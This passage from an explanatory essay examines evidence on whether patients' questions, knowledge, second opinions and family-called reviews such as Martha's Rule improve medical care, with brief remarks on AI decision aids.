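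The shortest list has three questions: what the options are, what good and harm each could do, and how likely each outcome is. Shepherd and colleagues (2011), in *Three questions that patients can ask to improve the quality of information*, tested it in Sydney with two standardised patients, actors who portrayed women with mild to moderate depression. Each actor visited the same 18 family doctors, in random order, but only one of them asked the three questions. The doctors had agreed to take part without knowing when the actors would come or what the study was about, according to an earlier account of the same trial, *Three Simple Questions to Implement Evidence-Based Practice and Increase Patient Involvement* (Barratt, Shepherd and colleagues, 2010). The actors secretly recorded the visits, and coders who did not know the purpose of the study scored the transcripts.

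Doctors gave better information when asked. On a 40-point scale for how well they discussed the evidence and the patient's preferences, they scored 21.4 with the actor who asked and 16.6 with the one who did not (difference 4.7, interval 2.3 to 7.0). On a 100-point scale for involving the patient, they scored 36 and 25 (difference 11.5, interval 5.1 to 17.8). Even when asked, they scored only about half the points on the first scale and a third on the second.

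The same actor asked the questions at every visit, so doctors may have talked more openly to her for some other reason, such as her manner. The Chinese antibiotic experiment avoided this weakness. It is also unsurprising that doctors talk more about likelihoods when asked about them. The researchers scored the conversation, not the treatment, so the trial can't show whether the questions would have corrected a bad decision.

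Still, like the question Kravitz and Halpern recommend, the three questions have the advantage that a doctor can't answer them just by writing a prescription. They also don't favour any particular treatment, so they should spoil fewer good decisions than the requests for antidepressants did, though the Sydney trial did not test this either.

Real patients will ask the questions if someone shows them how. In *Can consumers learn to ask three questions to improve shared decision making?*, 121 people watched a four-minute video in the waiting room of a reproductive and sexual health clinic. Afterwards, 69% reported asking at least one of the questions and 29% reported asking all three. Among those who had a decision to make, 87% asked at least one and 43% asked all three, by their own report. The study had no comparison group, so we don't know how many would have asked without the video. Some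 might have, because "What are my options?" is a natural question. Two weeks later, about half of those who replied could recall the questions.

The use of question lists has outpaced the evidence for them. The NHS leaflet *Ask 3 Questions* credits the Sydney trial, which consisted of 36 visits by two actors. Tracy, Ayre and colleagues note in *Question prompt lists and endorsement of question‐asking support patients* (2022) that some lists had been online for almost 15 years with little published data on what they achieve outside trials.

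### Getting aids to patients, and building them with AI

Decision aids have a similar gap between approval and use. According to Cochrane's announcement of the 2024 review, more than 90 clinical guidelines refer to the review, but getting aids into practice is still difficult. Giving patients an aid doesn't ensure that they use it. In the Dutch trial, the hospitals gave every eligible patient a personal login as part of normal care, and 68% of the participants used it. Most of them logged in once, and the median time online was 16 minutes. The participants had agreed to join a study, so ordinary patients may well use such a website less.

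Patients who understand least about their treatment might gain the most from an aid, but researchers know less about them. The 2017 edition of the Cochrane review called for more research with people who have low literacy. In the Dutch trial, patients with more education answered more of the factual questions correctly before and after the website was introduced, so the website did not close the gap. Simpler aids might help, though they would be somewhat less precise. Sprosen and colleagues describe a British study of breast-screening leaflets in which experts wanted detailed statistics and the public preferred simple explanations.

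*Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes plans for two randomised trials in neurosurgery at a Dresden hospital. Before seeing the doctor, patients will receive a plain-language version of their key documents that a language model has written and medical staff have checked. The trials will measure the quality of the conversation that follows.

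There is still little evidence on AI in shared decisions. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (2026) concludes that the evidence supports "cautious interest". One review it cites found 39 publications up to March 2024, but they ranged from trials to purely conceptual work, and the reviewers could not combine them into an average effect. In another review, patients often found AI-based aids understandable and useful, while clinicians worried about outdated information and missing risk factors.

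Some of the new aids also produce treatment plans. *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* (2026) describes a system that uses the preferences and clinical data of a young person with a chronic joint disease to produce up to two personalised drug plans. The researchers asked specialists and a second language model to assess the plans, and asked patients for their views. This tests whether the system is workable, but not whether it improves decisions.

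Such a system could use the patient's own records to take account of something like Tomás's heart failure, which a printed aid can't do. But a printed aid shows every option and leaves the choice to the reader. AI-written critiques that point out possible flaws in an answer also leave the decision to the person judging it. A system that narrows the options to two has already made much of the decision. Its plans may therefore influence patients as a doctor's recommendation does, and a family that sees only two plans can't easily ask about the ones the system left out.

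## Comparisons of patients who know more and patients who refuse treatment

Patients who have studied a decision aid still know far less medicine than their doctors, so trials of these aids can't show how much care would improve if patients knew everything their doctors know. Patients who are doctors themselves come close to knowing that much. If they get much better care than other patients, ignorance is probably doing a lot of harm. If their care is about the same, teaching patients more may not help much.

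Doctors also tend to be richer, healthier and busier than other people, and any of these differences could affect their care. Researchers call this *selection bias*. The groups differed before the comparison began, so a gap in their care may have nothing to do with what the patients knew.

### Military doctors as patients

*Is Great Information Good Enough?* (Frakes, Gruber and Jena, 2019) uses ten years of records from the US Military Health System, which insures service members and their families. The system uses one identifier for each person, whether as patient or provider, so the researchers could pick out about 35,000 military doctors among the patients.

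They compared the doctors with other military officers, who have similar pay and similar demands on their time. Everyone had the same insurance plan, which made treatment free. The researchers compared people at the same base in the same year and adjusted for age, sex, race, rank, other illnesses and how much care each person had needed the year before. They then compared the doctors' families with the other officers' families. A doctor's spouse can draw on the doctor's knowledge but otherwise lives much like any other officer's spouse.

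The researchers chose types of care on which medical opinion is fairly settled. Low-value care included chest X-rays before cataract surgery, and high-value care included statins for people with heart disease. Measuring both helps to detect selection bias. If doctors were just healthier than other patients, they would get less of both, but if they were using their medical knowledge, they should get less low-value care and more high-value care.

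| Type of care | Average rate, officers | Difference for doctors | Average rate, families | Difference for doctors' families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any caesarean | 31.0% | −1.7 | 27.2% | −1.7* |
| Caesarean, excluding twins, breech births and repeat operations | 18.4% | −2.9* | 12.5% | −0.8 |
| Chest X-ray before low-risk surgery | 9.6% | −2.2* | 5.9% | −1.7* |
| Any unnecessary test before low-risk surgery | 35.1% | −0.5 | 37.6% | −0.2 |
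| All recommended diabetes checks | 57.8% | +0.6 | 53.8% | +0.6 |
| Statins for at least 80% of the year, with heart disease | 46.7% | −1.7 | 31.9% | −1.4 |
| Share of days covered by a new blood-pressure drug | 72.3% | +1.9* | 68.7% | +0.4 |

Differences are in percentage points, and an asterisk marks those that are unlikely to be due to chance.

Frakes and colleagues conclude that doctors receive only slightly better care than other patients, and not always. In avoiding low-value care, doctors generally closed less than a fifth of the gap between other patients' care and the guidelines. About a third of low-risk operations on doctors still came with a test that guidelines advise against. On a longer list of 1.3 million low-risk operations, the researchers could rule out a difference in testing between doctors and other patients of more than about half a percentage point. They were less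 certain about diabetes, where doctors' care might have been anywhere from 3.8 points worse to 5.0 points better.

Doctors should be much better than other patients at spotting wrong advice, yet the care they receive as patients differs surprisingly little. Frakes and colleagues suggest that even almost fully informed patients generally defer to whoever is treating them. That would fit the surveys in which people feared seeming difficult, but the records contain no conversations, so we can't tell from them whether the doctors being treated kept quiet, objected and were overruled, or never thought about the test.

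Some of the doctors may have decided that the test wasn't worth an argument. A blood test cost them nothing and did them little harm. X-rays carry a small radiation risk, and doctors did avoid those more than they avoided blood tests. However, many of the tests required a separate visit on another day, which busy officers would presumably have wanted to avoid. For long-term medicines, ignorance may not be the main obstacle, since a doctor who knows what a statin does can still forget to take it.

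The researchers present their results as a rough upper limit on what informing patients could achieve, but the effect could be larger. A hospital that X-rays everyone before surgery will probably X-ray a patient who is a doctor too. If every patient knew the X-ray was useless, the hospital might change its routine, and a comparison of individual patients would miss that effect.

### Doctors' families in Sweden

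In Sweden, doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other people. *A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues, 2022) studied 63 guidelines using national records. Six covered antibiotics, 20 covered medicines for people aged 75 or over, 20 covered particular diagnoses and 17 covered pregnancy. About 149,000 of the 5.9 million people in the study counted as having access to expertise, meaning that they, their partner, a parent or a child was a doctor.

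Patients without this access followed the guidelines 54.4% of the time. Similar patients with it followed them 50.6% of the time, a gap of 3.8 percentage points (interval 3.5 to 4.1). For doctors themselves, the gap was 8.4 points. The overall gap shrank to 1.6 points when the researchers also counted people with a doctor in the extended family, and to 0.9 when they instead counted nurses and pharmacists in the close family as experts.

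Selection bias doesn't easily explain this result. People with higher incomes tend to follow guidelines more, so doctors' incomes should have pushed the gap the other way. Adjusting for five serious illnesses made little difference. Doctors' families do take more prescription drugs, but the gap was about as large for guidelines that recommend a drug (2.9 points) as for guidelines that warn against one (3.4 points).

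Selection bias could also arise from the choice of cases. The pregnancy guidelines, for example, covered only women who had bought the relevant drug in the two years before conception. If doctors' families buy some drugs more readily, the women in those families may have had different reasons for taking them than other women did. Finkelstein and colleagues therefore looked separately at the guidelines where access to expertise least affected who was included, and the gap was still 3.8 points.

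The researchers could not tell whether the doctors and their relatives were right to depart from the guidelines. Guidelines are written for typical patients, and an informed patient may have a good reason not to follow them. If Tomás were a doctor, he would know at once that his heart failure changes the case for radiation. A study that measured whether he followed a standard recommendation would count his better decision as a failure.

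The pregnancy results give this explanation some support, because informed women departed from the guidelines more often where the clinical case was weaker. The gap was 2.3 points for drugs to be taken only when clearly needed and 1.2 points for drugs not to be taken at all. For the guidelines on older people and particular diagnoses, the gap was 3.7 points where the evidence was weaker and 3.4 where it was stronger, a difference that could be due to chance.

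The gap was largest for antibiotics, at 5.2 points. Under the guidelines, patients should start with a drug that kills fewer kinds of bacteria, partly to slow the spread of resistance. Doctors who take a broader drug may be doing what is best for themselves but worse for other people. Knowledge led to less restraint with antibiotics here, whereas the informed students in China received fewer of them.

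The doctors may also have been overconfident. Finkelstein and colleagues cite research in which patients fared worse when their doctors departed from prescribing guidelines, and doctors could easily make the same mistake with their own care. Overconfidence would also help explain why the gap persisted for guidelines with strong evidence. People with a health professional in the family are healthier overall, but this is only weak evidence for ignoring guidelines, because such a relative can help in many other ways, such as noticing symptoms early.

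Both explanations could be true. The 3.8 points are a net figure. Some informed patients may have kept taking a heart drug that others would have neglected, while a larger number may have dropped or changed a drug for good or bad reasons. Separating the good reasons from the bad would require tracking the outcomes of patients who departed from each guideline. The records also don't identify who wrote each prescription, so a doctor who persuaded a colleague looks the same as one who acted alone.

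### Why childbirth may be different

Doctors are less likely than comparable mothers to have a caesarean. *Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2016) matched California birth records to the state's list of licensed doctors and found 3,286 doctors among women having their first baby. It compared these doctors with other mothers aged 24 to 45, in families where at least one parent had a college degree. Outside hospitals owned by a health insurer, 29.1% of the other mothers had a caesarean, and the rate for doctors was 2.1 percentage points lower after adjustment for medical risks and background.

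The whole difference came from caesareans that began after labour had started or been induced. Doctors were just as likely as other mothers to schedule a caesarean in advance, so a general dislike of surgery doesn't explain the result. The decision to stop labour and operate is often a matter of judgement, and a woman in labour can hardly get a second opinion. But she is usually awake, so what she knows can still affect the decision.

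In Texas, the gap was 2.8 points, and it varied with what the doctors knew. Doctors in the most relevant specialties, including obstetrics, surgery and anaesthesia, had a rate about 4 points below that of other mothers, while the difference for doctors in less relevant specialties was only about 1 point. If obstetricians were just being considerate to fellow doctors, both groups should have benefited similarly. However, an anaesthetist may know the obstetrician personally, so this doesn't completely rule out favours between colleagues.

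Johnson and Rehavi argue that financial incentives explain why a mother's medical knowledge affects her chance of having a caesarean. Obstetricians who charge for each service typically earn several hundred dollars more for a caesarean than for a vaginal birth. In California, one large health insurer runs its own hospitals, where most doctors are on salaries and the insurer bears the extra cost of surgery, so these hospitals have a reason to do fewer caesareans. The table shows the difference in adjusted caesarean rates, in percentage points, between each group and mothers who were not doctors and gave birth in hospitals not run by the insurer.

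| | Other hospitals | Insurer-owned hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Mothers who were not doctors | 0 | −4.9 |
| Doctors | −2.0 | −1.5 |

For most mothers, the chance of a caesarean depended heavily on how the hospital made its money. For mothers who were doctors, it hardly changed, and in the insurer-owned hospitals they had more caesareans than other mothers. We would expect this pattern if patients' knowledge protects them from the hospital's financial incentive, whether it favours more caesareans or fewer. The patient may not need to object, because in Johnson and Rehavi's model, as in other models of induced demand, an obstetrician is worse off for giving bad advice to an informed patient.

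Unlike the military and Swedish studies, this one also measured health. Outside the insurer-owned hospitals, mothers who were doctors had fewer severe tears (1.2 percentage points below an average of 8.9%) and fewer infections (1.2 percentage points below 4.5%), and their babies did at least as well as others. These mothers may have looked after their wounds better at home, which could explain some of the difference in infections. In the insurer-owned hospitals, mothers who were not doctors had more severe tears and more heavy bleeding than similar mothers elsewhere, so the incentive to operate less also caused harm.

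The evidence about incentives is weaker than the evidence about the caesarean gap. It depends on only 520 doctors who gave birth in the insurer-owned hospitals, and they had chosen that insurer. Johnson and Rehavi found no sign that doctors travelled further than other mothers to reach their hospital, but women could still have chosen for other reasons. Frakes and colleagues compared care from salaried doctors on military bases with care from civilian doctors, who more often charged for each service. They found that the gap between patients who were doctors and other patients was no larger where the incentive to operate was stronger.

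### Cancer patients who choose alternative medicine

Patients can also override their doctors without knowing much medicine. The National Cancer Institute describes a study of some of the most extreme cases, led by Skyler Johnson of the Yale School of Medicine. The researchers searched an American cancer database for people with breast, prostate, lung or colorectal cancer that had not spread to distant parts of the body. They found 281 who had chosen unproven treatments given by people without medical training and had received no surgery, chemotherapy, radiotherapy or hormone therapy.

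The researchers matched 280 of these patients with 560 who received standard treatment. The two groups were similar in type and stage of cancer, age, other illnesses, insurance, race and year of diagnosis. The table gives *hazard ratios*, which compare the two groups' death rates. A ratio of 2 means that at any given time, patients who chose alternative medicine were dying at twice the rate of the others.

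| Cancer | Alive after five years, alternative medicine | Alive after five years, standard treatment | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 54.7% | 78.3% | 2.50 (1.88 to 3.27) |
| Breast | 58.1% | 86.6% | 5.68 (3.22 to 10.04) |
| Colorectal | 32.7% | 79.4% | 4.57 (1.66 to 12.61) |
| Lung | 19.9% | 41.3% | 2.17 (1.42 to 3.32) |
| Prostate | 86.2% | 91.5% | 1.68 (0.68 to 4.17) |

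Selection bias probably makes some of these figures too low. Before matching, the patients who chose alternative medicine were younger and richer and had fewer other illnesses, which should have helped them live longer. Some may also have gone back to standard treatment at a hospital that didn't report it to the database. But other differences could make the figures too high. People who refuse all treatment may avoid doctors when something else goes wrong, and some may have been frailer than their records suggested. A hidden difference would have to raise the death rate several times over to fully explain the breast cancer result, but it could more easily explain part of the lung cancer result.

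These patients were also more likely to live in well-educated areas, so general education does not seem to have protected them from a very bad decision.

The prostate result could be due to chance, and five years is too short to judge a cancer that usually grows slowly. The result does not mean that Tomás could safely replace his urologist with a herbalist. If he chooses monitoring, he will still be under a doctor's care.

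Many more patients refuse only part of their treatment. The Yale group's follow-up study compared 258 people who used complementary medicine alongside some standard treatment with 1,032 similar patients who did not. Among patients with a recorded decision about radiotherapy, 53% of the complementary medicine group refused it, compared with 2% of the others. For chemotherapy, the figures were 34% and 3%. The complementary medicine group died at about twice the rate of the others (hazard ratio 2.08, interval 1.50 to 2.90). This estimate is not adjusted for treatment refusal, so the refusals may well explain much of the difference.

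### Stopping a drug after alarming news

People who refuse cancer treatment may do so for reasons connected to their health. Alarming news reaches many people at once, whatever their health, so it should allow a fairer comparison. Nielsen and Nordestgaard tried this comparison with 674,900 Danes who started taking statins between 1995 and 2010 (*Negative statin-related news stories decrease statin persistence and increase myocardial infarction*, 2015). They graded 1,931 news stories about the drugs, rating 110 negative and 731 positive, and estimated how many people each story had reached.

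About 14% of the Danes stopped early, meaning they did not collect a second supply within six months. Exposure to negative stories was associated with 9% higher odds of stopping early, and exposure to positive stories with 8% lower odds. Those who stopped early went on to have heart attacks at 1.26 times the rate of similar people who continued, and to die of cardiovascular disease at 1.18 times the rate.

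The second comparison doesn't show that the news caused the heart attacks, because it includes everyone who stopped early, for whatever reason. Most of them would probably have stopped without the news. Jerry Avorn of Harvard Medical School points out in Fox News' *Negative news about statins tied to people quitting the pills* that people who don't take their medicines are also more likely to smoke and less likely to exercise. Keith Neal, an epidemiologist, told the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, that people who are already likely to die may stop taking statins more often. He still thought the study was good evidence that statins save lives.

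Even the link between the news and stopping statins is uncertain. Avorn notes that negative stories about statins coincided with an equal drop in the use of blood-pressure drugs, which the stories were not about. People who started statins at the same time also saw much the same news, so any other change over those years could look like an effect of the coverage. Statisticians who reviewed the study for the Science Media Centre doubted that its simple adjustment for date was enough.

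A British controversy over statins gives clearer evidence that news can make people stop taking a drug. *Impact of statin related media coverage on use of statins* (Matthews, Herrett and colleagues, 2016) examined prescriptions before and after a public argument about the drugs' side effects that ran from October 2013 to March 2014. Afterwards, the odds of stopping were 11% higher than expected among people who took statins to prevent a first heart attack or stroke, and 12% higher among those who already had cardiovascular disease. The increase disappeared after six months. The coverage did not measurably change how many people at high risk started taking statins.

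This study compares the whole population before and after the coverage, so differences between people who stop and people who continue can't explain the increase. But the study did not follow the people who stopped to see whether they had heart attacks. *In the news to in the clinic*, an account from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, where most of the researchers worked, estimates that more than 200,000 people across the UK may have stopped because of the coverage.

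To estimate the harm, Matthews and colleagues assumed that the people who stopped taking statins had an average 20% risk of a heart attack, stroke or similar illness over ten years, and that statins cut this risk by 19%. On those figures, the drug would have prevented such an illness in about 4 of every 100 people who stopped for good. NICE's decision aid implies about 7 in 100 for people at the same risk. In their main estimate, the researchers also assumed that two-thirds of those who stopped would soon restart without losing any protection, which would reduce the 4 in 100 to little more than 1 in 100.

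*Statin Discontinuation and Cardiovascular Events Among Older People in Denmark* followed older long-term statin users who stopped, though not because of any particular news. Among people without earlier cardiovascular disease, those who stopped had major cardiovascular events at 1.32 times the rate of those who continued, or about one extra event a year for every 112 who stopped. This again compares people who chose to stop with people who didn't. Someone who becomes seriously ill may give up a preventive drug because of the illness, which may then cause the cardiovascular event.

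Doubts that come from a chatbot, as in the lawsuit over the Seattle woman with epilepsy, will be harder to study than those that come from the news, because a chatbot's answers vary by user and by day. Doctors may also not hear about these doubts. *The Statin Paradox* (2026), a review of why people stop taking statins, cites a survey in which only 45% of respondents had talked to their doctor about difficulties with the drugs, and 39% said they asked no questions and took what the doctor prescribed. According to the review, several of the studies it included had a high risk of bias.

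## Records of second opinions and of reviews called by families

Patients who doubt a doctor's advice can ask for a *second opinion*, an assessment of the same case by another advisor, which is safer than quietly stopping a drug. In English hospitals, patients and their families can also phone a separate clinical team when they think the ward staff are missing something. Either way, someone who did not give the original advice looks at the case, so patients don't have to change the first doctor's mind.

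Clinics and hospitals have recorded what happened in many thousands of real cases where a patient sought a second opinion or a family called for a review. It is usually easy to count from these records how often the second expert disagreed with the first, but much harder to find out which of them was right.

### How often the second doctor disagrees

In 2011 and 2012, the American company Best Doctors provided 6,791 free second opinions to people who had the service as a work benefit. The company collected each patient's complete medical records, and its doctors summarised the case and picked out the unresolved questions. A specialist then gave an independent assessment, and nurses judged whether it confirmed, clarified or changed the original advice.

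The specialists changed the diagnosis in 14.8% of cases and the treatment in 37.4%. They changed both in 10.6%, so more than two-thirds of the new treatment recommendations came without a new diagnosis.

Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues (2021), in *Patient-initiated second medical consultations*, reviewed 33 studies of second opinions patients had requested. The rate of disagreement varied a good deal with the illness and what the researchers counted.

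| Patients | How the second opinion differed |
|---|---|
| Lung cancer | Diagnosis 9%, stage of the cancer 13%, treatment advice 37% |
| Cancer surgery | Major difference in advice 16%, minor difference 16% |
| Breast cancer surgery (54 cases) | Treatment advice 20% |
| Children with blood cancers (37 families) | Treatment advice 35% |
| Eye hospital | Whether to operate 32% |
| Fibroid clinic | Diagnosis of fibroids not confirmed 13% |

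The doctors disagreed about treatment far more often than about diagnosis, both in lung cancer and at Best Doctors. The best treatment often depends on the patient's preferences, so if a second urologist recommended monitoring to Tomás, that wouldn't prove that the first had made a medical mistake.

The review's summary mentions a potential major impact on patients "in up to 58% of cases", which is easy to misread as 58% of patients. The figure comes from the lung cancer study, in which 53 of 91 discrepancies could have made a major difference to survival, illness or quality of life. The study included about 190 patients, so the rate was still high, at a little over one such discrepancy for every four patients.

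A study at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group that many patients visit for second opinions, found an even larger number. The clinic announced that as many as 88% of such patients go home with a new or refined diagnosis. The study covered 286 people whom primary-care clinicians had referred to the clinic's general internal medicine division in 2009 and 2010. Mayo's doctors confirmed the original diagnosis in 12% of cases, refined it in 66% and replaced it with a distinctly different one in 21%.

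Most of the 88% are therefore refinements. If a family doctor refers someone with "joint pain" and a specialist finds a particular kind of arthritis, the family doctor has done nothing wrong. Clinicians also tend to refer the cases that puzzle them, so the 21% isn't an estimate of how often family doctors are wrong in general. Some patients ask to be referred, but clinicians often suggest it themselves, so these cases weren't necessarily challenges by patients.

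### Whether the second doctor is right

The Mayo researchers measured diagnostic error by comparing the referring diagnosis with the final one. That is often reasonable, because the final diagnosis came later and usually with more information. But this method counts the final diagnosis as correct, so it can't detect cases in which Mayo's doctors replaced a right diagnosis with a wrong one.

We can learn little from a rate of disagreement alone. If two doctors choose between two possible diagnoses, each is right 92% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree in about 15 cases out of 100. That is roughly as often as the specialists at Best Doctors changed the diagnosis. Each doctor will be right in half of those cases, so patients who always follow the second doctor will avoid about seven of the first doctor's mistakes but accept about seven of the second's.

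We would also see about 15 disagreements in every 100 patients if the first doctor were right 89% of the time and the second 95%. The second doctor would be right in about ten of those disagreements, and following that doctor would give six more patients in every 100 the right diagnosis. A 15% disagreement rate is therefore compatible with either no benefit or a large one.

The specialists at Best Doctors probably knew more about each illness than the doctors they were checking, but they relied on records, while the first doctor had usually examined the patient. The 14.8% of diagnoses that changed falls within the 10% to 15% rate of diagnostic error that Greenfield and colleagues give for general medicine, but the figures don't show that the changed diagnoses were those errors.

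To find out which doctor was right, researchers need evidence that neither controls, such as what a surgeon finds during an operation or how the illness develops over the following months. The AMIE study used patients' later charts this way. Disagreements about treatment are harder to settle, because nobody sees how the same patient would have fared with the other treatment.

The case for second opinions is stronger in pathology and radiology. According to Greenfield and colleagues, research has firmly established that second readings in these fields reduce diagnostic errors. Hospitals routinely arrange many of these readings, whether or not the patient has doubts. Tomás might therefore gain more from asking another pathologist to reread his biopsy than from asking another urologist what to do, since a misreading would mislead every urologist who relied on it.

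A rereading would not help if the advice was wrong because nobody knew about his heart failure, but a second urologist who asks more questions might discover it. In one study in the review, 51% of patients thought the second doctor had answered their concerns better and given more information, and 39% thought that doctor had listened more.

A second doctor who knows the first opinion may look less hard for alternatives, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that the diagnosis is right. Best Doctors' specialists worked from summaries of complete records, which would normally include the original diagnosis, and Mayo's doctors presumably knew the diagnosis on the referral.

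If two doctors are each right 90% of the time and separately reach the same answer, that answer is right about 99% of the time. If the second doctor adopts the first one's answer in half of all cases, their agreement is right only about 94% of the time, though the patient hears the same reassuring news.

Hiding all of the first doctor's work would waste useful information, including test results and which treatments have already failed. A clinic could get most of the benefit of both hiding and sharing that work by giving the second doctor the results first, and the original diagnosis only after they have written down their own.

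Second opinions can also do harm by delaying urgent treatment or leaving a patient more confused. None of the 33 studies looked for unintended consequences, and none had a control group of similar patients who did not get a second opinion.

### Who asks for another opinion

People who seek second opinions tend to be middle-aged and better educated, with higher incomes. Greenfield and colleagues also found that women generally seek second opinions more than men do, and that people with private insurance or a chronic illness seek them more often than others. So the patients who have the most trouble questioning a doctor may also be the least likely to consult another one.

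Still, a second opinion seems to suit people who would not argue with a doctor. In one study in the review, 44% of patients who disagreed with their doctor about a diagnosis sought another opinion, as happened in 53% of disagreements about treatments other than drugs and 29% of disagreements about drugs. In the American survey on heart disease, only 14% of people said they would voice disagreement with a recommendation. The two studies used different questions and surveyed different people, but the gap makes sense because a patient can see another doctor without confronting the first.

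At a neurology clinic, 59% of patients seeking a second opinion hoped for a different diagnosis or treatment. At an eye hospital, 41% came because the first doctor had told them that no treatment was possible or that their outlook was poor. Such patients may have noticed a mistake or may be unable to accept bad news.

A patient who keeps asking doctors until one gives the hoped-for answer will often get it, whether or not it is right. If one doctor in ten would offer an operation that can't help, a patient who consults five doctors has a 41% chance of finding at least one who will. The patient can guard against this by deciding in advance how many doctors to ask and weighing all their answers.

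Patients like second opinions, but their satisfaction does not show whether the advice was better. In an Israeli survey, 91% of people who got a second opinion preferred it to the first. Among the neurology patients, satisfaction rose at first but returned within two years to its level before the second consultation. Of the 2,683 Best Doctors patients who answered a survey, 94.7% were satisfied, but only 61.2% planned to follow the recommendations. Many of the changes the company recorded may therefore never have affected patients' treatment.

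### Martha's Rule

A second opinion from an outside specialist is little use to someone who may be dying on a hospital ward. In the summer of 2021, 13-year-old Martha Mills fell off her bike and injured her pancreas on the handlebar. She developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at King's College Hospital in London. *Martha’s Rule and the perioperative team* (Blackwood, 2026) recounts that her mother, Merope Mills, repeatedly warned that Martha was getting worse. Martha died, and a coroner ruled in 2022 that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier.

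Mills described the case in *The Guardian* that September, and she and Martha's father, Paul Laity, campaigned for a change in the rules. The result, Martha's Rule, has three parts. Staff must ask every inpatient at least once a day whether they feel better or worse, and act on the answer. Any member of staff who thinks colleagues are not responding to a deteriorating patient can ask a different team for a review. Patients, families and carers can ask for the same review at any hour.

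The first hospitals began introducing the scheme in May 2024. NHS England's *Martha’s Rule rolled out to all acute hospitals* (2025) announced the scheme's extension to every acute hospital in England. The NHS standard contract requires these hospitals to have all three parts in place by 31 March 2027.

Royal Cornwall Hospitals' *Call for Concern (Martha's Rule)* tells worried families to speak to the ward team first. If that doesn't settle the matter, they can ring the critical care outreach team, made up of senior nurses with advanced clinical skills, at any hour. Northampton General Hospital's *Critical Care Outreach* team asks for the patient's name and ward, the caller's relationship to the patient and a brief description of the concern. It assesses every call and sends a practitioner to the ward where appropriate.

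Callers only have to say that someone seems to be getting worse. They don't need to name an illness, propose a treatment or convince the ward doctor. The team then examines the patient and decides what to do, so the family's call leads to a review without determining its result. In the American antidepressant trial, by contrast, even the general request made doctors more likely to prescribe.

*Getting rights right*, an article on the ethics of the scheme, argues that the lack of a second opinion can't fully explain Martha's death. It also points to doctors' unwillingness to listen or reconsider a diagnosis, poor communication, and a lack of respect for other people's concerns. A helpline lets a family bypass such a doctor, but the doctor may treat the next family the same way.

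Australian hospitals had similar schemes before England tried this, including Ryan's Rule and REACH, and the Royal Berkshire Hospital in Reading had run its own Call 4 Concern service for years. Chris Subbe, writing for the Royal College of Physicians, described a common fear that outreach teams would have to deal with trivial calls, even about the quality of the tea. Subbe expected few calls of any kind, and thought this both fortunate and unfortunate.

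### What the review teams find

NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) covers 13,481 calls between September 2024 and March 2026. The review teams recorded whether each call concerned *acute deterioration*, a rapid worsening of the patient's health.

| Caller | Calls | Concerned acute deterioration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |
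| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |
| All | 13,481 | 4,336 | 32% |

Calls from staff were about twice as likely as calls from families to concern a patient who was deteriorating. Training must explain part of this difference. Staff also have other ways to report a late scan or a rude colleague, whereas a family may have only this phone line. So the lower figure for families may partly reflect what they use the line for, rather than how well they recognise that a relative is getting worse.

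Even 29% is a strong signal, because a far smaller share of patients on an ordinary ward is probably deteriorating without a proper response at any given moment. A family's worry should therefore make a nurse much more suspicious than usual.

Patients who are deteriorating may be too ill to call. *Patient and relative understanding of Martha's Rule* notes that people find it hard to remember the procedure when they need it. Children depend on others to call. Of the 323 deterioration calls about patients aged 18 or under, families made 280, staff made 43 and the patients made none.

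The staff calls are evidence that deference to doctors has causes other than ignorance. NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* reports that staff had used the helplines 1,781 times by February 2026. Martha's parents took this as clear evidence that hierarchy and "some doctors' resistance to being challenged" affect hospital care every day. In a review of maternity care in Nottingham, many staff said senior clinicians and managers had silenced them when they raised safety concerns. The government responded in June by extending the scheme to maternity wards, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services* (2026).

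The team transferred the patient or referred them to a specialist after 574 (13%) of the deterioration calls. Another 1,930 calls (45%) led to some other change in treatment, and 1,832 (42%) led only to advice.

The transfers that ministers and NHS officials have described as potentially life-saving cover many kinds of care. Only 200 of the 574 patients are recorded as going to intensive care or a high-dependency unit, the next level down. Another 203 received specialist input or moved to a specialist ward, and the rest went to other hospitals, went to enhanced care or were recorded as "other". The changes in treatment were just as varied, and included 154 new medicines, 34 procedures such as operations, and 444 scans, blood tests and other investigations, which may have found nothing. In 57 cases the team moved the patient to end-of-life care, which may have been humane but was not life-saving.

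### What families notice before the score does

Hospital nurses already check for deterioration by regularly measuring each patient's heart rate, temperature and other vital signs and combining them into an *early warning score*. If the score reaches a set threshold, staff must call for help. *National formative evaluation of the implementation of Martha’s Rule*, the plan for a study of how hospitals use the scheme, says that undetected deterioration still harms patients despite these scores.

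From June 2025, hospitals reported whether the score would have triggered a review without the call. They had a score from before the call for 2,255 of 2,386 deterioration cases.

| Outcome of the call | Score would have triggered a review (439 calls) | Score would not have triggered one (1,816 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer of care | 21% | 14% |
| Other change in treatment | 62% | 55% |
| Advice only | 18% | 31% |

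In 81% of these cases, the score was too low to trigger a review. But 69% of the calls with low scores, 1,248 in all, led to a transfer or another change in treatment. In 77% of the cases with a score from the time of the review, that score was also too low, so the low scores weren't simply out of date.

Records of reviews called by families are some of the best evidence that laypeople can help an expert system by supplying information only they have. A mother knows how her daughter normally talks and eats, so she can notice a change that doesn't affect her daughter's pulse or temperature.

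When an early warning score reaches the threshold, the outreach team should come anyway, so the family has less reason to ring. We would therefore expect the calls to be mainly about patients with low scores, and the 81% does not mean that the scores miss four in five deteriorating patients. The figures also include calls from staff, who probably made about a third of the deterioration calls in this period. Some of those staff may have relied on clinical experience and had no private information.

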